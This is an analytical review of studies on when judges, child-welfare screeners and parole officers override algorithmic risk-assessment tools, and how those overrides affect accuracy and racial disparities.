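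Grimon and Mills suggest that the teams were making this kind of judgement, which would explain how they protected children better without investigating more of those with high scores. The trial did not measure how much each child would gain from a visit, so this interpretation is plausible but untested. The trial also took place in one mostly white and fairly prosperous county, where teams made decisions together. A screener working alone on a telephone hotline might use the same score differently.

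Some of the people who evaluated these tools also had a stake in them. Rhema Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado tool and co-authored the study that found small, fading effects. Her research centre also supplied the scores and random assignments for Grimon and Mills's trial, which is part of a wider research programme she helps to lead. Grimon and Mills registered their plan in advance and took their main outcomes from hospitals, which had no part in the screening decisions. These choices make their result harder to influence than one based on the agency's own records, but a replication by a team unconnected to the developers would still be valuable.

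## Judges who depart from a risk assessment

In Colorado, child-welfare teams relied mostly on their own judgement and still made better decisions when they could see a score. Bail judges' own judgement seems much less helpful. Angelova and colleagues estimate that in the mid-Atlantic city, judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. They compare each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate, so the increase comes from which defendants the judges released, not how many.

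In the 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues estimated that about 90 per cent of the 62 judges did worse than the tool and about 10 per cent did better. They give the same percentages in the abstract of the later version in the *Review of Economic Studies*. A machine-learning model using the same facts as the city's points table would have had a misconduct rate about 0.4 percentage points lower than the tool's, and 95 per cent of judges did worse than that model.

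### Judges, the tool and a lottery

The researchers also compare the judges with a lottery that releases the same share of defendants at random. The lottery would release a cross-section of everyone arrested, so its misconduct rate would be the same as if the city released everybody, which they estimate at 14.7 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of judges did worse than the lottery.

This result is much less certain than the comparison with the tool. Allowing for sampling error, the true share could be anywhere from about 40 to 97 per cent. The result also depends entirely on the 14.7 per cent estimate, which implies that the people in jail were safer than the people judges released.

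The lottery also shows that the tool itself achieves little. If the city had followed every recommendation, it would have released 84.5 per cent of defendants, with a misconduct rate of 13.8 per cent, only 0.9 points better than chance. The average judge's overrides therefore raised the misconduct rate by more than twice as much as the tool's ranking lowered it.

Angelova and colleagues calculate that letting the tool choose whom to release, at the judges' existing release rates, would prevent about 300 offences a year and save about $2.8 million. Releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year and recover about $58 million in earnings and government benefits, apparently with a lower misconduct rate than under the judges. The $58 million figure relies on the less reliable estimate.

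Chance explains only part of the differences between judges. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose estimated misconduct rate was one point above the tool's in the earlier half had a rate that was, on average, 0.69 points above it in the later half.

Judges differ in how well they rank defendants by risk, as well as in how lenient they are. Their release rates ranged from just over 70 to more than 95 per cent, but misconduct did not rise with the release rate. If all the judges ranked defendants equally well, the lenient ones would have had more misconduct, because they would have released everyone the strict judges did plus some riskier people.

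### What the better judges did differently

The researchers put judges in a weaker group if there was at least a 90 per cent probability that they did worse than the tool, and put the rest in a better group. The better group can therefore include judges who probably did a little worse than the tool. On average, the weaker group's misconduct rate was 3.5 points above the tool's and the better group's was 1.5 points below it. These averages imply that the better group handled roughly a fifth of the cases.

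Both groups of judges overrode the tool about equally often, at the same risk scores, and for defendants with similar records. Both were about 2 percentage points more likely to release someone facing a drug charge than the score alone would suggest, and 13 to 15 points less likely to release someone on probation or parole. A supervisor who saw only the tool's inputs and the judges' decisions would struggle to tell the groups apart.

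Judges' experience, political affiliation, law degrees and earlier work as prosecutors also did not predict who was in the better group. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in it, but this was the only significant result among eight characteristics and could be due to chance.

#### Facts outside the score

Angelova and colleagues trained one model to imitate the better judges' decisions and another to imitate the weaker judges' decisions, using only the facts that the tool uses. The two models performed about equally well, and both came close to the tool. The better judges did better than their model, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that the better judges improved their decisions by using information the tool doesn't use, and that the weaker judges made worse decisions when they tried to do the same.

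The report the judges see contains some of this information. Weaker judges were harsher than better judges on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which is a strong predictor of risk. They were more lenient toward defendants charged with violence against an adult and those for whom a pretrial officer had noted aggravating factors, although both predict misconduct.

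These habits explain only a small part of the 3.5-point gap between the misconduct rate under the weaker judges and the tool's rate. A model of these judges' decisions based on the tool's inputs had a misconduct rate 0.7 points above the tool's. Adding the other facts in the report raised this to 1.0 point, leaving about 2.5 points unexplained. The judges usually decide from the report before the hearing, which lasts less than five minutes, so they have little other information. The researchers attribute most of the unexplained gap to noise and inconsistency.

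But noise can't explain all of it. A judge who decided purely at random would have a misconduct rate of 14.7 per cent, and one who mixed some randomness into a useful ranking would have a rate between that and the ranking's own. The weaker judges had a rate of about 17 per cent, so they must have been detaining people who were safer than average, unless the 14.7 per cent is too low.

Both explanations may be partly right. A judge can have a consistent quirk that won't show up in a model of the whole group, because her colleagues have different ones. Each judge would then be biased, even though the differences look like noise across the group. If the 14.7 per cent estimate is a point or two too low, the typical judge does about as well as a lottery rather than worse. The tool's advantage would probably shrink too, since the researchers estimate its misconduct rate in the same way.

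#### Better predictions or better conditions?

The two groups also attached different conditions to release. The table compares them for defendants with the same risk score.

| Condition | Better judges compared with weaker judges | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Money bail | 9.9 points less often | 5.0 |
| Supervision before trial | 12.8 points more often | 5.8 |
| Drug or alcohol conditions | 9.3 points more often | 3.2 |
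| No contact with the victim | 7.2 points more often | 2.5 |
| Mental-health conditions | 1.3 points more often | 1.1 |

Money bail requires a judge to guess what a defendant can afford, and the report doesn't cover his finances. If she sets bail at $5,000 hoping to keep a dangerous man in jail, he may raise the deposit, while a harmless man stays in jail because he can't. The weaker judges did particularly badly when they set money bail.

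The other conditions, such as drug treatment or supervision, may prevent arrests, which is a problem for the study's main interpretation. The researchers treat a defendant's behaviour after release as something the judge predicts, whatever conditions she sets. But a judge may seem good at choosing whom to release when her results come from conditions that help those people avoid arrest. This may explain the success of some of the 10 per cent of judges who did better than the tool, and a tool combined with the same conditions might match them.

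#### A violent case the day before

A shocking case can also sway judges. Angelova and colleagues studied what happened after a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide, rape or similar crime while on pretrial release. Usually another judge had released that person, so the case gave the judge little information about the next defendants. Yet over the following four shifts, release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points, and stricter overrides rose by about as much. By the fourth shift, release rates were back to normal.

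Release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points among the weaker judges and barely changed among the better ones, though the difference between the groups is borderline significant. The effect was larger for people on probation or parole, whom judges already treat more harshly than the risk score warrants.

The researchers call this an overreaction, partly because misconduct among released defendants did not fall. That is weak evidence. Even if 30 per cent of the extra people detained would have committed misconduct, about twice the usual rate, detaining them would have lowered the rate among those still released by only about a point, which is too small to detect reliably when the estimate has a standard error of 2.5 points. The quick return to normal is stronger evidence, since a judge who had learned something about risk would have no reason to forget it within a few shifts.

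#### What the judges said

In a survey, 28 of the judges rated how important 19 factors were to their decisions about whether to impose money bail. The better judges and the others put similar weight on the facts the tool uses. The better judges were 16 percentage points more likely to put a high weight on mental health, addiction and financial resources, and 19 points less likely to do so for demographic facts such as race and gender.

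Both differences are at the edge of statistical significance, and judges may not report their reasons accurately. Still, their answers fit the court records, which show that the better judges set money bail less often and ordered drug treatment more often. The researchers suggest teaching judges which outside facts matter and telling them about the characteristics of released defendants who later failed. Nobody has yet tested whether this would make weaker judges better.

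### The opposite result in Dane County

In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool would have done worse than the judge. It would have imposed cash bail on many more people who would have committed no crime if released on a signature bond. It was not clearly better or worse at avoiding the opposite mistake, which is giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime. Llama 3, a language model they tested on the same cases, was also harsher than the judge and made more unnecessary cash bail decisions.

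Showing the judge the recommendation made little difference to how often the judge was right. The researchers then looked for cases where it would help. The best simple rule was to show the recommendation only when the scores for missed hearings and new crimes were both fairly high and the tool had flagged a risk of violence. This would have cut the judge's error rate by about one percentage point. A similar rule for when the judge should defer to the tool would have cut it by 0.4 percentage points on cautious assumptions.

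Less rigorous studies are a little more favourable to the tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe Viljoen and colleagues' meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, in which risk assessment was associated with somewhat less incarceration and slightly less reoffending. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the Dane County result deserves more weight.

#### A harsher threshold

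The findings from the two courts conflict on whether the tool alone would do better than the judge, and much of the conflict may come from how the researchers made the comparison. Angelova and colleagues adjust the tool to each judge's release rate, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues use the Dane County tool's recommendations without adjustment. In the 943 cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, the tool recommended cash bail in 344 and the judge imposed it in 238.

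To see how much this matters, suppose that neither the judge nor the tool can tell risky people from safe ones, and that a quarter of every group would commit a new crime, the same share as in the trial.

| | Cash bail | Unnecessary cash bail | Signature bond, then a new crime | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 238 | 179 | 176 | 355 |
| Tool | 344 | 258 | 150 | 408 |

Even if the tool and the judge were equally bad at predicting, the tool's error rate would be 5.6 points higher because the tool is harsher. When most people would stay out of trouble, the harsher of the two makes more mistakes, as long as wrongly harsh and wrongly lenient decisions count equally. The Dane County result therefore doesn't show that the judge ranked people better than the tool did. To test that, researchers would have to raise the tool's threshold until it recommended cash bail for only 238 people.

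The same adjustment matters much less in the mid-Atlantic city, where the tool recommended detention in about 15.5 per cent of cases and judges detained 17 per cent, so the judges were slightly harsher. Evaluating the tool at its own threshold would not make the judges look better.

Ben-Michael and colleagues' comparison is still the right one for a county deciding whether to follow the tool as it stands. A tool with the wrong threshold will do harm if everyone follows it, however well it ranks people. But the county could fix that by changing the threshold, without having a person correct each case.

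#### A different tool, and only one judge

The Dane County tool may also predict less well than the mid-Atlantic city's tool, which the city built from local cases and which predicts almost as well as the machine-learning model. Danser and colleagues suspected that the Dane County tool did not sort defendants well by risk. A review of six pretrial tools, including this one, found that they gave the higher score to the riskier of two people 64 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A poor fit to local cases could easily remove most of that small advantage over guessing.

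The Dane County paper also describes the same judge deciding cases with and without the tool. This keeps differences between judges out of the comparison, but the results may reflect that judge more than judges in general. If one in ten judges in Dane County could outperform a tool, as in the mid-Atlantic city, the trial might have happened to study one of them. Settling this would require a second trial with many judges rather than further analysis of the first.

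The Dane County judge also had more information, including the police account of the arrest and sometimes the lawyers' arguments. In the mid-Atlantic city, the prosecutor almost never attends the hearing and public defenders say little. The Dane County trial gave no clear sign that the extra information improved the judge's overrides, although better information should help.

Finally, Angelova and colleagues count missed hearings as well as new arrests, while the main Dane County results count only new crimes. A person given cash bail in Dane County may also pay it and go home, so the judge's harsher decision is less final than detention. Given these differences, the two studies are compatible. The mid-Atlantic study is good evidence that most judges there rank defendants worse than a simple tool does. The Dane County trial is good evidence that one county's recommendations were too harsh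 to follow automatically, but it is little evidence of whether judges or the tool ranked people better.

### How judges misread risk

Studies that compare judges with an algorithm they never saw help to explain why overrides go wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a predicted 75 per cent risk of misconduct nearly as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. Stricter judges detained more people from across the whole range of risk, not just more of the riskiest.

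Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that the judges' mistakes were related to the current charge. A judge might release a man with a long record of missed hearings because his current charge was minor, and keep another with almost no record in jail because his charge sounded serious. The judge is giving the charge too much weight, but the override feels well founded because the charge is a real fact about the case.

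The simulated algorithm could have cut misconduct by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without more misconduct, but not both in full. A model that merely imitated the judges also did better than they did, because it applied their usual reasoning consistently. The weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city showed the same pattern.

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, used the same court records but made fewer assumptions about what judges want to achieve. He estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. This doesn't contradict the 90 per cent in the mid-Atlantic city, because 20 per cent is a minimum and the two figures measure different things. A judge can do worse than a tool because of noise, without making systematic mistakes.

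Rambachan also found that an algorithm would improve on the judges if it took over only the decisions in which they made systematic mistakes. If it took over every decision, the result would depend on how the public weighs crime against detention. These findings support limiting overrides where judges are known to make such mistakes more strongly than they support abolishing them altogether.

Judges may also use much less of the available information than they think. Dhami and Ayton (2001) gave judges a set of bail cases and found that a rule based on two factors best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the judges. Such shortcuts can work well, but they are a poor basis for an override if the tool has already counted both factors.

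Most people who are refused parole eventually leave prison, so researchers can check their estimates against what happens after release. *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions* tested its algorithm on people whom a board had refused and who were released at the end of their sentences. It estimates that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate. The check is imperfect because these people were older at release than when the board refused them, but few bail studies have anything comparable.

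### Sentencing for more than risk

A judge may fully agree with an offender's risk score and still reject the sentencing recommendation based on it. In Virginia, a tool introduced in 2003 recommends some low-risk offenders for an alternative to prison. A judge may still imprison one of them because of the harm the offender did, or to deter others. A judge may also spare a high-risk offender prison because he is young, which can make him less blameworthy even though it makes him more likely to reoffend.

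Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied these departures in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that an offender's age, marital status and employment all predicted more lenient sentences than the tool advised, while race predicted departures toward longer sentences for Black offenders. The tool's influence on judges weakened over time, the opposite of what we would expect if they were growing dependent on it.

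Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations to divert people from prison. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. The Virginia legislature had wanted to keep low-risk people out of prison, so by that standard many of the judges' departures worked against the tool's purpose.

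The estimate of reoffending is tentative because the researchers assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges imprisoned the more dangerous people at each score, the estimate is too low.

Even a perfect estimate would not show whether the judges were wrong. Someone who thinks prison should depend mainly on risk will object to their overrides, while someone who thinks it should depend on what the offender deserves may approve of most of them. A court could make the disagreement easier to judge by asking each judge to state separately whether she disputes the risk score and whether she is departing from it for another reason, since only the first answer can be right or wrong as a prediction.

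### Overrides in probation and parole

Probation and parole officers decide how closely to supervise people who live in the community. The missing-outcome problem is milder here, because researchers can see whether each person is arrested again. But supervision may change what people do, and researchers can't see how a person would have behaved under a different level of supervision.

Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States. A tool uses 15 factors to give each person a score from 0 to 18 and assigns one of four levels of supervision. Officers can change the level with a supervisor's approval, and did so for 10.6 per cent of people, nearly always to raise it.

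| Reason for override | People | Average score | New arrest within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on sex offences | 12,321 | 6.2 | 13.6% |
| Other policy, such as severe mental illness | 1,931 | 8.5 | 23.8% |
| Officer's own judgement | 13,228 | 6.1 | 15.0% |
| Whole sample, with or without an override | 259,571 | 7.4 | 18.9% |

The overrides made the levels worse at predicting who would have a new arrest, and the first row shows why. Suppose 1,000 people are at the highest level and half of them go on to have a new arrest. If officers add 500 people, of whom 13 per cent have a new arrest, the rate at that level falls from 50 to about 38 per cent, so being placed there is a weaker predictor of a new arrest.

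More than half of these overrides followed a policy, so they reveal little about officers' skill. The policy on sex offences may also be reasonable even though it lowers accuracy. An agency might supervise sex offenders closely because a new offence would be serious, even if it is unlikely. The test counts an arrest for shoplifting the same as an arrest for rape, so it can't show whether the extra supervision is worthwhile.

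The overrides based on an officer's own judgement are more informative. The people whose levels were changed this way had fewer arrests than average, but they also had lower scores, so the fair comparison is with other people the tool placed at the same level. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, an earlier study by Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, covered 58,524 assessments from 2012 and 2013. People with an override had new arrests about as often as others at their original level. Officers who moved someone up had apparently not spotted a higher risk, unless the closer supervision had removed it.

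#### Similar results elsewhere

Cohen and colleagues also review research on other tools, with mostly similar findings. Wormith and colleagues (2012) followed about 26,000 people under supervision in Canada. Officers overrode the tool for 35 per cent of those convicted of sex crimes and 15 per cent of the rest. They raised the risk level for 14.9 per cent of the whole sample and lowered it for 1.6 per cent. The final levels predicted every measure of reoffending less well than the original ones.

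Schmidt and colleagues (2016) found the same in a much smaller sample of young Canadians, where every override raised the risk level. In McCafferty's (2015) study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, overrides were rarer, at 7 per cent, and the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant. We would expect this even if the overrides were poor, because a few bad changes have little effect on an average over thousands of people.

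In a Canadian study by Guay and Parent (2018), officers lowered the risk level for 144 people and raised it for 93. Even though most of these overrides were lenient, the final levels for these 237 people predicted less well than the original ones. Excessive caution therefore does not fully explain the problem, though the sample is small for that conclusion.

#### Stricter supervision in Georgia

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) reaches a more favourable conclusion about parole officers in Georgia. The state's tool scores parolees from 1 to 10 and recommends standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialised supervision for 9 or 10. The researchers studied 8,352 parolees with scores next to one of these thresholds. Officers chose stricter supervision than the tool recommended for 1,254 of them and more lenient supervision for 941.

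Within three years, 55 per cent of parolees whose officers overrode the tool to be stricter had a new arrest, compared with 62 per cent of those whose officers followed it. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Assamidanov and Powell estimate that stricter overrides reduced the rearrest rate by 5 to 8 percentage points. More lenient overrides made no significant difference.

The paper concludes that officers used their discretion well, but the study can't establish this because its main analysis compares parolees who had an override with those who did not, and officers chose which parolees to override. The paper says that parolees were matched with officers at random, so researchers could run a strong test by comparing parolees whose officers often override the tool with those whose officers seldom do.

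Assamidanov and Powell argue that their estimate is too cautious, because officers reserve stricter supervision for more dangerous people. The parolees whom officers moved to stricter supervision did have more arrests for violence. But they were also about a year older on average and had fewer felony and drug arrests, which usually point to a lower risk of any new arrest. Officers may have picked people who might do something terrible but were less likely to be arrested for any offense.

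The federal and Georgia studies draw opposite conclusions from a similar pattern. In both, people whom officers moved to a higher level had fewer new arrests than the comparison group. Cohen and colleagues treat an override as a prediction, so an upward move followed by no arrest counts against the officer, whereas Assamidanov and Powell count it in the officer's favour because they treat the override as an intervention. Neither study can separate prediction from intervention, because the officer predicts a person's behaviour and tries to change it with the same decision.

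Georgia's lenient overrides may be better evidence of officers' skill than the stricter ones. The parolees given lighter supervision had more felony arrests and past parole failures than average, yet they did about as well as others did under the recommended level. If close supervision prevents arrests, officers must have been good at spotting who didn't need it. If it doesn't, the lower arrest rate after stricter overrides probably reflects whom the officers picked, and Georgia could supervise many more people lightly without an increase in crime.

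## When overrides widen or narrow racial gaps

In Virginia, judges' departures from the sentencing tool tended towards longer sentences for Black offenders. Yet Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that introducing the tool changed racial disparities in sentencing, as Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023) report in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. Both findings can be true, because the first compares judges' sentences with the tool's recommendations and the second compares them with sentences from before the tool. Both results would follow if judges had always been harsher to Black offenders and mostly carried on as before.

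### The gap depends on the baseline

Suppose a child-welfare agency receives reports about 100 Black children and 100 white children but has only enough staff to investigate 92 of the 200. The racial gap is the difference between the number of Black children and the number of white children it investigates.

| Who chooses the 92 | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50 | 42 | 8 |
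| The tool alone | 56 | 36 | 20 |
| Screeners who can see the tool | 52 | 40 | 12 |
| Someone who knows which children are in most danger | 48 | 44 | 4 |

The screeners' overrides narrow the gap from 20 under the tool alone to 12, but it was 8 before the tool was introduced. The comparison with the tool alone is the one a county needs if it is considering whether to end its screeners' discretion. A county deciding whether to buy the tool needs to compare the gap with what it was before.

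The last row shows how much of the gap reflects real differences in danger, but researchers can only estimate it because of the missing-outcome problem. A smaller gap is not always fairer. If that row were 54 and 38, a gap of 16, the screeners' gap of 12 would be too small, and they would be leaving some Black children in danger.

Overrides can also be accurate on average and still create a racial gap. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 Black and 100 white defendants, and 20 in each group would fail, meaning they would miss a hearing or be arrested again. A judge detains 20 of the Black defendants, 12 of whom would have failed, and 4 of the white defendants, 3 of whom would have failed. Her overrides correct 15 of the tool's mistakes and add 9 new ones, so she is more accurate than the tool. But she has detained five times as many Black defendants as white ones from two equally risky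 groups, perhaps because she looks harder for warning signs in Black defendants' files. Someone who checked only her overrides would find that most were right in both groups. They would see the unfairness if they also checked the people she released, who include 17 white defendants who would fail and only 8 such Black defendants.

### Bail judges in Kentucky

In an earlier study than the one on bail recommendations described above, Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, explain that this made the racial gap in money bail wider than both baselines a court can observe, the gap before the tool and the gap the tool alone would have produced.

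A statewide gap like this can arise even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Suppose judges in one county receive lenient recommendations for 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and override 10 per cent in each group. In another county, judges receive lenient recommendations for 500 defendants in each group and override 30 per cent. Across both counties, judges override 17 per cent of the lenient recommendations for white defendants and 27 per cent of those for Black defendants, because a larger share of the Black defendants are in the stricter county.

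Researchers can separate the two explanations only by comparing defendants who have the same score and appear before the same judge. The difference matters for policy because training judges to treat Black and white defendants alike would not reduce a racial gap that comes from differences between counties. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, Albright found that judges responded differently to a score depending on the defendant's race, which suggests that strict counties do not fully explain the gap.

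### Screeners in Allegheny County

Unlike the Kentucky judges, child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County narrowed the racial gap. Cheng and colleagues first estimated that the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points in investigation rates, compared with 9 points for screeners who used it. The county then told them that their data contained errors, such as identification numbers shared by several children, and sent corrected records. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations for reports that screeners were free to dismiss.

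| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, investigating scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

This comparison does not hold the investigation rate constant. The researchers chose 15 as the threshold because the tool's display labels such scores high risk. By the corrected figures, that threshold would mean investigating about 59 per cent of these children, while the screeners investigated 47 per cent.

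The same data suggest that the tool's gap would still be much wider at the screeners' rate. If the county had investigated only the children the tool flagged, about 27 per cent of the total, the gap would have been 11.7 points. Matching the screeners' rate would take a threshold between that rule and a score of 15, so the gap would probably be between 12 and 18 points.

It is less clear whether the screeners were less accurate than the tool alone. The tool was right 4.5 percentage points more often than the screeners in the original data, but 2 points less often in the corrected data. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data can show which is more accurate. The measure is also unreliable because it counts a decision to investigate as right if the agency later removes the child or receives another report, and both outcomes depend partly on whether the agency investigated.

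#### Many overrides can shrink a gap on their own

Cheng and colleagues report that screeners dismissed reports about 22.3 per cent of all Black children when the tool would have investigated, compared with 17.6 per cent of all white children. This difference does not by itself show that the screeners spotted where the tool was unfair to Black families and corrected it, because the tool would have investigated many more Black children, which gave screeners more chances to disagree with it about them. The comparison changes if we calculate override rates for each kind of recommendation, using the paper's counts from the original data.

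| What the tool would have done | What screeners did | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Dismissed | 31% | 35% |
| Dismiss | Investigated | 45% | 40% |

The screeners were slightly harsher towards Black families on both kinds of recommendation, but the gap still fell from 20 points to 9 because they overrode so many of both. If they had overridden each kind at its average rate regardless of race, the gap would have fallen to about 5 points, and if they had tossed a coin for every child, it would have disappeared. A gap smaller than the tool's is therefore weak evidence that anyone was correcting the tool's unfairness.

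The harsher treatment doesn't prove bias either. Among the children the tool would have selected for investigation, 52 per cent of Black children and 44 per cent of white children had scores high enough for a flag. The screeners may have been responding to this difference in predicted risk, or to more serious allegations.

#### Before and after the tool

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) covers 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, before and after the county introduced the tool. Most alleged neglect, and screeners were free to dismiss all of them. Before the tool, screeners investigated reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports involving only white children. Introducing the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Among reports with the same score and similar allegations,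 the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and fell by 3.1 points.

Most of the change in the racial gap came from families with scores of 18 to 20, most of whom the tool flags for investigation. The gap in that group fell by 6 points, or 65 per cent, and stayed lower. The overall gap fell sharply in the first year but later grew back part of the way.

These results are compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding. Suppose 60 of 100 Black families and 40 of 100 white families have high scores, and screeners always investigate 30 per cent of low-scoring families. Before the tool, they investigate 60 per cent of high-scoring Black families but 45 per cent of high-scoring white families. With the tool, they investigate 65 per cent of both.

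| Who decides | Black families investigated | White families investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 48 | 36 | 12 |
| Screeners with the tool | 51 | 44 | 7 |
| Tool alone, investigating every high score and no low score | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The tool's racial gap exists because more Black families have high scores. The screeners' original gap existed partly because they treated families with the same score differently. The gap was smallest when screeners used the tool, because seeing its scores made them more consistent and their frequent overrides kept them from reproducing its gap.

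In this example the gap narrows mainly because screeners investigate more white families, and there are signs that this also happened in Allegheny County. After the tool arrived, the share of reports that screeners dismissed but that ended in a child's removal within six months fell by 22 per cent for white families and by 11 per cent for Black families. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the tool drew attention to white children in danger whom screeners had missed.

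They also estimated the gap between children who were equally likely to end up in foster care within six months if the agency left them at home, which is the closest any of these studies comes to the perfect-prediction baseline. The gap fell from between 8.8 and 10.4 to between 6.2 and 7.2, with ranges given because of the missing-outcome problem. Foster care is an imperfect measure of danger. The researchers cite work from Michigan in which reports about Black children were 55 per cent more likely to end in foster care than reports about white children with the same potential for maltreatment.

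The direction of the change is more certain than its size. Stapleton and colleagues' simple comparison shows a fall of only 0.7 points, although they counted children instead of reports and had only 19 months of data from before the tool. Neither estimate of the change in investigations uses a comparison county, so other events around 2016 could have contributed. For removals from home, Rittenhouse and colleagues could use abuse reports as a comparison, because state law requires the county to investigate all of them. The racial gap in removals fell by about half relative to those reports, a borderline significant result. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool, so an independent team should repeat the analysis.

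Rittenhouse and colleagues also calculated a racial gap for each of 29 screeners who had worked both with and without the tool. Several had very large gaps before the tool arrived, and the gaps varied much less between screeners afterwards, so some of the original disparity depended on who answered the telephone. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that senior screeners investigated far more often than junior ones at the same score, but found no evidence that the effect of experience differed between Black and white children.

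### A small number of Black children in Colorado

The Colorado trial in *Better Together* randomised access to the score, so other changes over time can't explain its results. But only 170 of the 4,681 children were Black. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children nearly twice as often as other children, even at the same score. The difference was greatest, at 60 percentage points, for children with below-average risk. When teams could see the score, they investigated low-risk Black children about as often as other low-risk children.

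The smallest group in this comparison had as few as 23 children, perhaps from ten families, since the average report names more than two children. A team makes one decision for the whole household, so a few unusual families could have produced much of the difference. For Black children across all scores, access to the tool lowered the investigation rate by an estimated 13 percentage points, but that estimate is also imprecise.

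In Colorado the gap narrowed mainly among low-risk families, and in Allegheny County mainly among high-risk ones, possibly because Allegheny County's tool came with instructions for the highest scores, whereas Colorado's only displayed a number. Seeing a low number may have reassured Colorado teams that were needlessly worried about a Black family.

Grimon and Mills also looked at gaps in harm to children, measured by hospital visits. Without the tool, Black, Hispanic and low-income children and girls had more harm-related visits than other children. These gaps were 50 to 80 per cent smaller with the tool, but none of the reductions is statistically significant. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant result for the four groups combined, which the researchers later traced to an error in how their software ran the test. They argue from the data that the tool is still unlikely to have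 widened the gaps for Hispanic children, girls and low-income children, but they are more cautious about Black children because the study included so few.

The baseline matters here too. Teams with the tool investigated fewer low-risk Black children than teams working alone. Compared with a simulated policy of letting the tool decide, teams with the tool also seem to have protected Hispanic and low-income families from a disproportionate number of investigations. A county that made only one of these comparisons might credit all the improvement to the tool or credit the staff, depending on which one it made.

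### What screeners thought they were doing

In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. Three screeners and two supervisors described the score as extra information to consider alongside the rest of the report. Four screeners and three supervisors said they did not base decisions on race, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". But five screeners said they did consider race in one respect, because they thought people report Black families too readily and tried to allow for it.

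These accounts may not explain the figures well. The decisions in the data were at least three years old, and the interviewers showed people statistics on the racial gap before asking them how they kept decisions fair. Someone who has just learned that her office narrowed a gap may think of reasons she didn't have at the time. The override rates above also give no sign that screeners were more lenient towards Black families once we account for the tool's recommendations.

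Still, any agency will face the question of whether an override reflects knowledge, a different goal or bias when the expert is making up for a tool she thinks is unfair. Some of the overrides described in the interviews plainly reflect knowledge. One family had used public behavioural-health services more than 50 times and had a score of 20, but the child in the report was already in custody, so the screener thought an investigation would be pointless. Another screener described a family that the agency had just investigated and cleared. An anonymous caller then made the same allegation, and the score was high again. Black families tend to have more contact with public agencies, so overrides like these could narrow the racial gap even if the screener never thought about race.

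Other overrides depended on a general belief about the tool. Nine of the 13 people thought it scored families too high if they had a long history with public agencies and too low if they had little. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a screener who saw no relevance in a prison term from ten years earlier. Such claims about prediction can be wrong. One screener said that families on welfare scored higher than similar families with private insurance, but the tool had stopped using welfare records in 2018. She might still have been right about other records that poor families are more likely to have, such as treatment at a public clinic.

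The county could test such beliefs by comparing families with the same score but different histories with public agencies. If children in families with long histories later come to less harm, the screeners who discount those histories know something useful. If the children come to just as much harm, discounting the histories is a bias, even though the screeners are trying to be fair.

Beliefs about who gets reported are harder to classify. One screener, reviewing a report about a white 15-year-old who needed nine root canals, said his dentist had known about the missed appointments for five years and had not reported him because he was white. If people are slower to report white families, the number of past reports understates the risk to white children relative to Black children. Allowing for this could make predictions more accurate, and it might be worth building into the tool.

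But a pattern across thousands of reports doesn't show which report is unfounded. A screener can see from the allegation that a caller has mistaken swearing for abuse, but if she discounts a report because the family is Black, she is using race itself as evidence, which discrimination law may forbid, and she may leave a child in danger. In Allegheny County, after the tool was introduced, 2.7 per cent of reports involving Black children were dismissed and then followed by a removal within six months, compared with 1.2 per cent for white children. These cases show that fewer investigations are not automatically good for Black children, but the gap doesn't prove that screeners were too lenient with Black families. A group with more children in danger will have more such cases even under a single standard, and the removals may themselves reflect bias.

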